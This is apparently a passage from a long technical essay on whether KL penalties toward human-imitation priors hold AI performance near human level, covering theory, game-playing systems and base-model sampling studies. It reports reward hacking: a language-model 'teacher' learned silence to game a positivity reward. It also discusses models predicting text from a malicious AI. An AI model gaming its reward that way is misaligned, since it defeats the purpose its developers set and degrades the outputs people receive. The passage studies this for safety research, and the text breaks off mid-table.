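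The same thing can happen within one document. If the prompt contains ten words that are each twice as likely to come from an ordinary author as from the expert, the expert's share falls from one in a thousand to about one in a million. Writing like the expert from then on adds 13.8 nats of KL divergence instead of 6.9. A long record of average work therefore increases the penalty for excellent work.

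The prior becomes narrower as the context reveals more about the author. An anonymous question allows many kinds of answer, however good the model is, but a system that imitates one named person over several months may have very little room to vary its answers.

Developers could deliberately restore some variety. They could predict what the person would do if the options came in a different order, if the room were slightly warmer or if a random word had just come to mind, and then combine the results. People often miss a good plan because it didn't occur to them, and these small changes might bring it to mind. But the changes can also make the results less useful. For example, what someone would wear in a warmer room is a poor guide to whether they need a jacket today.

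The narrowing argument works best for familiar situations, where the model has plenty of evidence about what people do. In a new kind of situation, even an ideal predictor should be uncertain.

### A single charge for near-optimal behaviour

That uncertainty is the basis of the main theorem in Cohen and colleagues' paper at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They consider an agent that takes one long sequence of actions, in which trusted people choose the first actions and a reward-seeking policy chooses the rest.

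The reference policy is an ideal Bayesian imitator of those people. It assigns a starting weight of 2^−L to every computer program that might be generating their actions, where L is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs start with more weight. Programs that predict the people's actions well then gain weight, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no real computer can carry it out exactly.

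The theorem applies after an event that has never occurred before and that a short program can recognise. From that moment, some policy achieves nearly the highest value possible, as calculated from the imitator's own predictions of how the world will respond. The policy's KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of the agent's life stays below a limit that doesn't grow with the length of that life. The limit also doesn't depend directly on how much human behaviour the imitator has learned from.

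To prove this, Cohen and colleagues take each program that predicts the people's actions and build a variant of it. The variant behaves identically until the event happens, then searches for a near-optimal policy and follows it. Its extra instructions recognise the event, compute the quantity that the policy maximises, specify how high a value to aim for, and run the search, which adds only a small constant to the length. Together they make the variant at most Δ bits longer than the original, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. Both programs make the same predictions until the event happens, so no amount of human data can change the ratio of their weights. When the event happens, at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is on programs that follow the near-optimal policy.

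The rest of the calculation is the same as for the expert author. Every course of action is at least 2^−Δ times as probable under the imitator as under the near-optimal policy, so the KL divergence is at most ln(2^Δ) = Δ ln 2, or 0.69 nats per bit. The theorem as printed divides Δ by log 2 instead of multiplying. With natural logarithms, this gives a bound of 1.44 nats per bit, which is still valid but about twice as large as the one the proof gives.

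A switch that takes 20 bits to describe adds at most 13.9 nats of KL divergence, and one that takes 1,000 bits adds at most 693. Spread over a million actions, 693 nats is about 0.0007 nats per action, but the total is far more than the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for a short continuation. Cohen and colleagues give no figure for Δ, which depends partly on the choice of programming language.

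Collecting more human data hardly helps. A policy uses none of its KL budget while it imitates people, so it can do that until a suitable event happens and then change its behaviour. More data rules out the simplest events, because they have already happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which continue to meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

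The theorem also depends on a gap between the imitator and the people it imitates. Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but an imitator with limited evidence assigns a 1% probability to pressing it. An agent that presses it 1% of the time has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the person. Training makes the person's divergence from the imitator small, but this doesn't limit how far a policy close to the imitator can diverge from the person.

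Cohen and colleagues present this as a safety problem because they assume that near-optimal policies for an imperfect reward are dangerous. It also counts against the ceiling claim, because holding a policy within a fixed number of nats of an ideal imitator does not keep its performance near human level.

How much of this carries over to real systems depends on computing power. A program that searches every possible policy for the best one is short but would take impossibly long to run. The ideal imitator can still give weight to the search's results because the theory ignores running time. A language model can't give a cure for malaria a reasonable probability just because the instruction "find a cure for malaria" is short. It can switch with little KL penalty to behaviour that is both easy to describe and easy to carry out, but superhuman engineering probably isn't both.

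### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. The trained policy played a teacher in a written conversation. The unmodified base model played the student and was also the reference policy. A classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as a reward. The conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

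They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the policy never learned anything. They then built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation, and gradually raised the budget to 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments at 20 nats and four at 10, and discarded one of the four because its reward rose much less during training than the others' did.

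With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence leaves room for many more replies within the 256 tokens. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more of them. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After several empty messages, the base model predicts another, so continuing the silence adds very little divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher also moved toward silence but was not reliably silent.

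The quality of the teaching fell as the KL budget rose. Cohen and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. It rated the untrained model above the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and above the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. It rated the 10-nat teacher above the 20-nat teacher 82% of the time.

They then trained the policies further on 512-token conversations with the same total KL budgets, halving the divergence allowed per token. The 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often. If the average per token determined how strange a policy looked, the longer conversations should have looked more normal. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

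A policy can always do something that the reference does in only one of 22,000 conversations and still diverge from the reference by only about ten nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the trained policy is further from people than from the model of people, as in the example of the button.

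The experiment shows that a few nats of KL divergence are enough for a large and lasting change in behaviour. But it does not show that they are enough for superhuman skill, since the silent teacher taught worse than the one it replaced. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test the link between high reward and simplicity. Silence probably earned the highest reward, but it is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

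### A stricter model of the human

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring divergence from a more cautious imitator. This imitator considers a set of plausible explanations of the person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Where the explanations disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person, and anything the person would never do has zero probability.

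In theory, the agent's requests for help become rare, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities stays finite however long the agent runs. But nobody knows how to build a practical version of this agent, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble of ordinary models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible.

A penalty toward this stricter reference comes much closer to capping performance near human level than a penalty toward an ordinary human prior does. Cohen and colleagues concede that any penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could limit superhuman intelligence. Their paper offers "no roadmap to A+ performance", only one to performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic. Even that seems possible only because a policy can combine actions people might take to get a result they would rarely or never achieve.

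Readers who discussed the paper by Cohen and colleagues on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how serious this limit is. One wrote that the plan works until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another replied that anyone who can generalise from past rewards to a new situation can probably generalise from normal behaviour as well. A third thought rewards generalise further, because people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if it took steps they would never have considered. On that view, limiting the steps an AI can take rules out many good results along with the bad ones.

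The danger in the theorem comes from adding reward to imitation. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that an advanced system trained only to imitate humans would threaten humanity. This is compatible with the theorem because a program with a weight of one in a million almost never affects what a pure imitator does, but reward training can find that program's behaviour and make it certain with a KL divergence of 13.8 nats.

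### Authors who are not human

When a model of human text assigns some probability to superhuman work, it may be because an AI could have produced that work. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of a record of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, the most likely explanation was that two outstanding people had played it, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. The same inference applies to any kind of work, even if the training data contains no examples of superhuman AI, as long as the model assigns some probability to such an AI being the author.

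Suppose a model assigns a one-in-a-million chance that a document's author is an AI that always produces work of the required quality. The table shows what happens as that quality becomes rarer among human authors.

| Chance that a human produces the work | Chance that the author is an AI | Cost with human authors only | Cost with AI authors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.9 nats | 6.9 nats |
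| 1 in a million | 50% | 13.8 nats | 13.1 nats |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 20.7 nats | 13.8 nats |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | almost 100% | 46.1 nats | 13.8 nats |

Once the work is rarer among humans than AI authors are among all authors, the KL divergence needed to produce it stops rising, because the policy can imitate an AI instead. An extraordinary result that seems to require 46 nats may require only 14. Jermyn raises the same worry about quantilizers, that the less likely the imitated agent is, the more likely it is to be something other than a person.

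The table assumes that the model can produce what such an AI would write. A weaker model can only guess, and its guess may be no better than human work. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that the weaker model could still be dangerous, just as it would be unwise to trust a person who was doing their best to act like a malicious superintelligence.

There is a little evidence that language models' predictions allow for AI authors. In the paper's example, an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, generated a short article about the future of AI and then attributed it to "an AI writer". But when the attribution came at the start of the article, the model gave a human name, Sophia. The model had also been trained further after learning to predict text, which may have made it more likely to mention AI.

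Fiction and fraud are other possible sources. A document titled as the definitive textbook on an unsolved problem may be an April Fools' joke, which is much easier to write than a real one. A reliable checker would reject the fake, but a learned judge might reward it, and training would then raise its probability along with that of any genuine solution.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* also gives a reason to expect a ceiling. A model that predicts only present-day text will not show an ability that nobody now has, even if the model has it, because no plausible author could have written the result. Developers might get around this by labelling training documents with their dates and asking the model for a document from the future. But a powerful AI is more likely to have written a document with a later date.

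The paper considers several ways to keep the imagined author human. Developers could train only on older text, remove machine-written text from the data, or describe a world where a disaster has stopped computer chip production. None of these fully solves the problem. If the model already assigns some probability to a malicious AI that could fake the evidence, then for conditions less probable than that, the AI will tend to be the more likely explanation. Feeding the results of one run into the next makes the problem worse, because a year of research that appears overnight is even harder to attribute to people.

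For this reason, *Conditioning Predictive Models* places the limit of safe use at the most that any conceivable group of humans could do. That is well above what a typical person can do, and could include the results of a long research project that nobody has carried out. The paper also advises against asking for more than the model can do, because that makes the model more likely to predict text written by an AI without improving the result. Developers could make progressively less likely requests, measure the quality of the results, and stop when they no longer improve. This avoids needless risk, but would not stop a model with abilities beyond the human limit from exceeding it.

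## Game-playing systems tied to human play

Games offer the clearest test of whether the penalty caps performance near human level, because researchers can measure both a program's strength and how closely its play matches human play. They can use match results to rate the program on the same scale as people, and records of human games to count how often it picks the move a person picked. Programs have also played chess and Go better than any human for years, so the games themselves allow play well above human level.

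### Imitation alone

The chess program Maia is the closest thing in chess to an unmodified human prior. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) started from the network design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, but trained the network on games between people on the website Lichess. They left out AlphaZero's search through possible continuations, so Maia picks a move straight from the network's probabilities. They made nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. The average rating on Lichess was 1525, and 10% of players were above 2000.

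Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that Maia predicts the exact human move up to 53% of the time. Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, matches about 43% of human moves, and the conventional engine Stockfish matches about 38%. *Maia-2* (2024) covers all skill levels with a single model. The version described on the project's website, Maia Chess, can imitate players at any rating from 600 to 2600.

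A model can predict a player's moves well and still play worse than the player. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, report that the weakest Maia chess models seem to beat the people they copy when the models always play the move they consider most likely, because this averages out individual mistakes. But training on stronger players improves the models by much less than the difference in strength between the players. The strongest of the nine models falls hundreds of rating points short of the 1900-rated players it learned from, except in very fast games. Similarly, Go programs that only imitate the games of top players have got no further than the middle of the expert range on online servers.

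The likely reason is that strong players calculate several moves ahead, while Maia chooses moves without searching. If so, adding search should help most when people have more time to think, as Jacob and colleagues found. A short search improved the accuracy of predicting 1900-rated players' moves by 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and by 2.2 points in the slowest games tested. For 1500-rated players, the gains were 0.2 and 0.7 points. A human prior can therefore start out weaker than the people it models, like the imitation Sudoku player, and some of the KL divergence is then needed just to reach their level.

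### Beating every player in the data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the averaging effect directly. They trained small language models on text records of Lichess games, without showing them the board or the rules, and limited the data to players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

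The results depended on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's move probabilities. At temperature 1 the model samples from the probabilities it learned, and near 0 it almost always plays its most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players at any temperature.

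Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model needs a low temperature to beat the best player it learned from. A model that perfectly learns the average of several players and samples from it at temperature 1 earns the average of their scores. Always playing its most probable move avoids this limit because it works like a majority vote, the kind of noise removal Cunningham described.

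In chess, most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a small number of positions. Across 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, it raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until one serious blunder, and lowering the temperature removes many of those blunders.

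The vote works only if players make different mistakes, which may explain the failure at 1500. In common positions, moves in the data varied less as the rating limit rose. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that a 1500-rated player isn't a noisy version of a 2000-rated one. They say their results are not evidence that a model can find novel solutions beyond those of a human expert. The two successful models outperformed everyone in their data by playing moves that those players already favoured.

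Low temperature is an inefficient way to get this improvement, because it probably uses much more KL divergence than necessary. If the favourite move has a probability of about one half, as Maia's prediction rates suggest, always playing it takes at least 0.69 nats per move, or 26 nats over the 38 moves of an average game in the experiment. By comparison, a player rated 500 points below its opponent scores about 5%, and raising that to 50% takes at least 0.8 nats per game. This minimum may be unattainable, because a player can't choose the opponent's replies. Still, most of the 26 nats probably come from removing harmless variety, such as a choice between two equally good openings.

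### Adding reward in StarCraft

DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) added reward and a KL penalty to imitation. It plays StarCraft II, a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. A game lasts around ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained a network to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then trained it further on 16,000 wins by players rated above 6,200. The imitator's average rating was 3,699, above 84% of human players but about 2,500 points below the players in the second set. By the paper's rating formula, it would beat such a player about once in 190,000 games. This extrapolates the formula a long way, but if it holds, a system that matched those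 players would need a KL divergence from the imitator of at least 5.4 nats per game.

In the next stage, copies of the agent played against a growing league of earlier versions and of specialists trained to find their weaknesses. The copies earned 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and received a penalty whenever their action probabilities differed from the imitator's. Part of the time, they also earned a reward for following the order of buildings and units from a randomly chosen human game. After 44 days, the three final agents, one for each of the game's playable races, had ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 against people online. This placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players.

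In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues added one use of human data at a time. The table gives each agent's Elo rating, on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "Elite" opponent scores 603. The last column applies the paper's formula to the rating difference between neighbouring rows.

| Use of human data | Elo | Predicted win rate against the row above |
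|---|---|---|
| None | 149 | – |
| Imitation only | 936 | 98% |
| Reward training that starts from the imitator | 1,020 | 58% |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 | 83% |
| The same, with human building orders as well | 1,540 | 64% |

Reward training added 464 points to the imitator with the penalty and 84 without it. Vinyals and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of discovering strategies. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first tries aircraft, and random experimentation will almost never produce the thousands of steps needed to build an air force and use it well. The penalty keeps such strategies in the agent's repertoire until it learns to win with them.

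This is good evidence that a KL penalty can raise performance, at least for a fixed amount of training. But the experiments used one map, one pairing of races and ten billion steps, and every test opponent came from training that began with human data. They don't show whether the penalty would hurt performance if training went on much longer.

### Why AlphaStar stopped among the best humans

AlphaStar reached the level of elite human players but did not clearly surpass them. Dario Wünsch, a professional player known as TLO who worked on the project, had a rating of about 6,335, higher than those of all three agents. Under the rating formula, the best agent had a 46% chance of beating him and the weakest had a 19% chance.

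The KL penalty is only one possible reason, because AlphaStar also played under restrictions meant to make the contest fair. It could take at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds, saw the map through a camera view like a human player's, and reacted with a delay. In December 2018, an earlier version with looser limits on its actions and no camera restriction won all ten games against two professionals, TLO and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. TLO was not playing his usual race. A prototype with a camera view then lost to MaNa. The later agents were also still improving, from the top 0.5% of players after 27 days of league training to the top 0.15% after 44.

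The human data may have restrained AlphaStar. Its interface allowed a few things that people can't easily do, such as selecting any group of units anywhere on the map, but the agent didn't seem to exploit them. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the human prior, which fits the ceiling claim as far as individual tactics go. TLO likewise judged that AlphaStar's control was precise but within what a human could theoretically achieve. To measure how much this weakened AlphaStar, the researchers would have had to repeat the full 44-day run with a weaker penalty or none.

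### Search that stays close to human moves

The work by Jacob and colleagues comes closer to varying the strength of the tie and nothing else. They took finished imitators, three Maia models for chess and their own network for Go, and added Monte Carlo tree search, a method of looking ahead that tries out one line of play at a time. Each trial is a playout. At every position along the line, the search picks the move with the highest value of

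average result so far + c · (human probability of the move) · √(total playouts) / (1 + playouts of this move).

The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to the human model. With a large c, the search distributes its playouts across moves much as people distribute their choices, and with a small c it favours the moves with better results. The program then plays each move with a probability equal to its share of the playouts.

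With only 50 playouts per move, the search made the programs much stronger and, at most settings, more human-like. The win rates in the table come from matches against the same network without search, with each draw counted as half a win.

| c | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: win rate | Go: human moves predicted | Go: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
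| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

The chess figures are for the model of 1900-rated players, and the Go figures are for a model of professionals. In both games, the programs play most like people at c = 2. At c = 1, they win more than 90% of games and still predict human moves better than the imitation models do. They predict human moves less well than the imitation models only at c = 0.5.

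So strength and similarity to human play rose together for a while, which wouldn't happen if there were a simple trade-off between them. This is probably because the imitators were too weak to be good models of their players, and looking ahead corrected a very unhuman fault. A 92% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 430 rating points. Since the strongest Maia model started hundreds of points below its players, that lead may do little more than bring it level with them, but Jacob and colleagues didn't test the programs against people. The last row of the table suggests that beyond this range, more strength does make play less human-like.

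### A divergence in the other direction

Search of this kind is closely related to the KL penalty. Jacob and colleagues rely on an analysis by Grill and colleagues (2020), which shows that the search approximately maximises the expected result minus a multiple of a KL divergence from the human model. But this divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in language model training, because it averages over the human model's moves instead of the new policy's.

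Reversing the divergence makes a large difference for rare moves. Suppose the human model gives a move a chance of 1 in 10,000, and a new policy plays it 90% of the time, keeping the other moves in their old proportions. The usual divergence is 8.0 nats, and the reversed one is 2.3. If the move had a chance of one in a million, the usual divergence would rise to 12.1 nats, while the reversed one would still be 2.3. The reversed divergence is large for a policy that abandons what people do, and infinite if the policy completely drops a move that people sometimes play, but it barely depends on how unlikely the new move is under the human model.

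The search still stayed close to human play, partly because it was so short. With c = 2, the bonus for trying a one-in-10,000 move is about 0.0014 after 50 playouts, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1, so the search will usually never try that move, even if it is good. The bonus doesn't reach 0.1 until about 250,000 playouts. The penalty also weakens as the search gets longer, because its strength is roughly c divided by the square root of the number of playouts. It falls from about 0.29 after 50 playouts to 0.004 after 250,000. A longer search is therefore more likely to find a move that humans rarely play, and is penalised less for playing it.

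Jacob and colleagues say that the exact form of the penalty made little difference for their purposes. That is plausible for moves that people play fairly often, but the form would matter for a system whose strength depended on moves that people almost never play. The chess and Go results therefore don't show how many nats of the usual KL divergence a given gain in strength requires.

### Diplomacy, where human habits are part of the game

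Systems that play Diplomacy again use the KL penalty in its usual direction. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players reveal their orders at the same time, and they rarely succeed without help from others. In the no-press version, they can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

Jacob and colleagues built agents that looked one turn ahead and had a KL penalty toward an imitator, a model of human players. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as well as the imitator did and scored about 1.4 times as much as it did against a group of imitators. With a strength of 0.001, the agent scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted people better than that search did. Every version, including the one without a penalty, could choose only from at most 30 actions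 that the imitator considered likely, so none could take a truly inhuman action.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added reward training through self-play and called the result Diplodocus. They held a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four agents, and the people didn't know which player was the agent.

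| Agent | Use of human data | Rank among 43 regular players | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | KL penalties toward a human model | 1 | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a wider range of strengths in training | 3 | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | Learned to beat human imitators, with no penalty on its own play in training | 6 | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | None | 32 | 13% ± 3% |

Seven equally skilled players would each average 14.3%. Three expert players who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which all chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest. But the margins in the table are single standard errors, and the person in second place averaged 25% over 13 games. Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament doesn't conclusively show that Diplodocus outperforms the best humans.

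DORA, by contrast, learned entirely by playing itself, without human data, and reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, it does well with copies of itself but poorly with other players. Agents trained through self-play can settle on conventions for cooperation that no person uses, which leaves them unable to coordinate with people.

Starting from a human model doesn't solve this on its own. In games against a mixed pool of programs, DORA scored 13%, and a version that began from human imitation but trained without a penalty scored 15%. The Diplodocus agents, which trained with a penalty, scored 28% and 29%. AlphaStar also gained much more from keeping the tie to human play during training than from starting with a human model.

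Diplodocus was only weakly restrained in its own play, however. After the first turn, it chose its moves with a penalty strength of just 0.0001, on scores between 0 and 1. At that strength, raising an action's expected score by a tenth of a percentage point makes it about 22,000 times likelier relative to the alternatives. The stronger penalties, up to 0.1, applied to the agent's model of the other players. Diplodocus used human data mainly to predict what people would do, and it was free to exploit those predictions when choosing its own moves. Knowing human habits is a large part of the skill in this game, so a penalty can help for a reason that would not apply to proving a theorem.

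### AlphaGo and move 37

Go has no partners to coordinate with, and its strongest programs stopped relying on human games. DeepMind's AlphaGo began with a network that imitated human games. Vinyals and colleagues note that this network then served as the prior for a tree search. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play with no human games and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a different search, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the human data. But the win does show that imitation was not needed to reach superhuman strength in Go, whereas AlphaStar's designers found it critical in StarCraft.

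AlphaGo's most famous move was the 37th of its second game against Lee, which commentators at first took for a mistake. DeepMind estimated that a human player would have chosen it about once in 10,000 times. A policy certain to play such a move has a KL divergence of ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, from a human prior that assigns it that probability. Ten moves in one game, each equally unlikely given the ones before, would bring the divergence to 92 nats, and the human prior would produce that combination once in 10⁴⁰ games.

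A KL budget of 10 nats per game would allow one such move but not ten. A KL penalty can allow all ten. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns 0, and the unusual move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. The best policy under the penalty will play it more often than the ordinary moves once β is below about 0.0054. If each of ten such moves adds five percentage points to the chance of winning, the same β is enough for all of them, because the reward grows in proportion to the divergence.

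A superhuman result may not need any move this rare. If a human prior could beat an opponent of Lee's strength in one game out of 1,000, a policy that always won might need as little as 6.9 nats, less than move 37 alone requires. It would win through combinations of moves that people do play. The overlap between human and superhuman play gives some support for this. Jacob and colleagues found that a superhuman version of KataGo, an open-source Go program, picks the same move as a human professional about 43% of the time, compared with 58% for their imitator.

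However, the 43% agreement rate doesn't show how unlikely the other moves would be for a human. If a program made 100 moves in a game, and the human prior gave each of the 57 non-matching moves a 2% chance, those moves alone would add about 223 nats of divergence. KataGo was not trained to stay close to human play, so its games are little help in estimating the smallest divergence that would make a program superhuman. That minimum could be anywhere from a few nats to a few hundred, so a tight KL budget might allow nearly all of KataGo's strength or very little of it.

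The KL penalty also depends on when the human games were played, because human players gradually adopt moves that machines discover. Jacob and colleagues trained their Go model on professional games from 1900 to 2014, before AlphaGo. Suppose that model gave one of AlphaGo's moves a 1 in 10,000 chance. A policy certain to play the move would then be 9.2 nats from the model. If players copied the move until its chance rose to 1 in 100, the same policy would be only 4.6 nats from a newly trained human model.

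### From games to open-ended work

Games give fairly strong evidence against one version of the ceiling claim. A system can start from human play, train with a KL penalty throughout, and still improve from ordinary ability to the level of the best professionals. In StarCraft, the smaller experiments suggest that the penalty sped up learning. The total penalty grows with the length of a task, but this did not stop the system from reaching that level, even over thousands of actions.

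There is much less evidence above the level of the best humans. AlphaStar and Diplodocus ended up among the best humans, and the penalty on Diplodocus's own moves was very weak. The clearly superhuman programs, such as AlphaGo Zero and the two-player version of DORA, had no penalty for departing from human play. A direct test, which none of these experiments ran, would be to train Go programs under several KL budgets, measured in the usual direction, and record how strong each became.

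Open-ended work also differs from games, and the differences don't all support the same answer. The result of a game is exact, so a policy can't raise its reward by fooling a judge. Games can also be repeated quickly and in parallel. Each AlphaStar agent in training played 16,000 matches at once, so even very rare successes can occur and be reinforced. A biologist who has to wait months for an experiment can't search like that, so a shortage of successes is a more serious obstacle in such work.

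Go also offers far fewer options than mathematics. A Go board has at most 361 points to play, so even a brilliant move is one of a few hundred possibilities. A new proof may run to thousands of words, and the human prior may give its central idea a probability far below 1 in 10,000. However, chess and Go reward many small advantages, which a program can gather from moves that look ordinary. Some engineering is similar, such as finding and fixing hundreds of small faults in a large program. The results from games are encouraging for such work, but they are much weaker evidence about a problem that depends on one idea nobody has had.

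## Sampling from an unchanged language model

Researchers can estimate how many nats a result requires by giving a language model the same problem many times, without any reward training. If the model succeeds once in k attempts, a policy that always succeeds has a KL divergence from it of at least ln k nats. One success in 256 attempts corresponds to 5.5 nats, and one in 16,384 to 9.7. Even 16,384 attempts at one problem therefore correspond to only about the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for a 24-token continuation.

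### From attempts to nats

The usual statistic is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1/k and k is large, pass@k is about 63%, so all k attempts fail about 37% of the time.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a standard method to reduce this noise. They draw n answers, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of k answers contains at least one correct answer:

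pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 3 correct answers out of 1,024, for example, pass@256 is 58%. When k equals n, as at the end of each of their curves, the estimate for a problem can only be 0 or 1.

A benchmark's average score hides large differences in how much divergence each problem takes to solve reliably. Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model, solved 10.2% of a set of olympiad-style problems on the first attempt and 69.1% within 256 attempts. If every problem had a 10.2% success rate, 256 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Instead, some problems take almost no divergence and many take several nats. For the 31% that the model didn't solve in 256 attempts, the experiment gives only a lower limit on the divergence needed.

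If k attempts at a problem all fail, they set a lower bound, slightly below ln k nats, on the KL divergence from the original model needed to solve it every time. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, calculate that if 8,192 attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700 with 95% confidence. This gives a bound of 7.9 nats, compared with 4.5 nats after 256 failures. In either case, the true figure could be 10 nats or 1,000.

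### What can distort the estimate

A correct final answer doesn't always come from correct reasoning. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model (the model before reward training) had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On 2024 AIME problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. So most of the rare successes were real, though the sample was small. Programming problems are a better check, because a guessed program almost never passes a full set of tests.

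A model may also have seen a problem and its solution in its training text. If it has, its success rate measures recall and can greatly understate the divergence needed to solve a new problem of the same difficulty. One of Yue and colleagues' programming benchmarks uses problems from August 2024 to January 2025, which reduces this risk for models trained on older text.

Formatting can cause errors in the other direction, because base models often write a correct answer in a form that the checker rejects. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model of that name, cites these errors as one reason to judge base models on many attempts. Wu and colleagues rewrote the checking rules for several puzzles to accept, for example, fractions in a different notation. Without such corrections, some of the nats would go only toward learning to format an answer.

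Both groups sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and excluded the least likely tokens, which together made up about 5% of the probability at each step. Their success rates therefore come from a modified version of the model's distribution. Under these settings, the model can never produce a solution that needs even one excluded token, although that solution's probability in the original distribution may be far from negligible.

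### Where the base model catches up

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six benchmarks. They sampled up to 128 answers per problem on the easier benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the harder ones. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with images.

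The trained models were clearly better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than the trained one at 128 attempts. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

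Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but doesn't give it new ways of reasoning. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts tested.

Their own training runs had more mixed results. The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen2.5-7B solved during training with GRPO, a widely used reward-training algorithm.

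| Training steps | Olympiad-style test, 1 attempt | Same, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | Same, 256 attempts |
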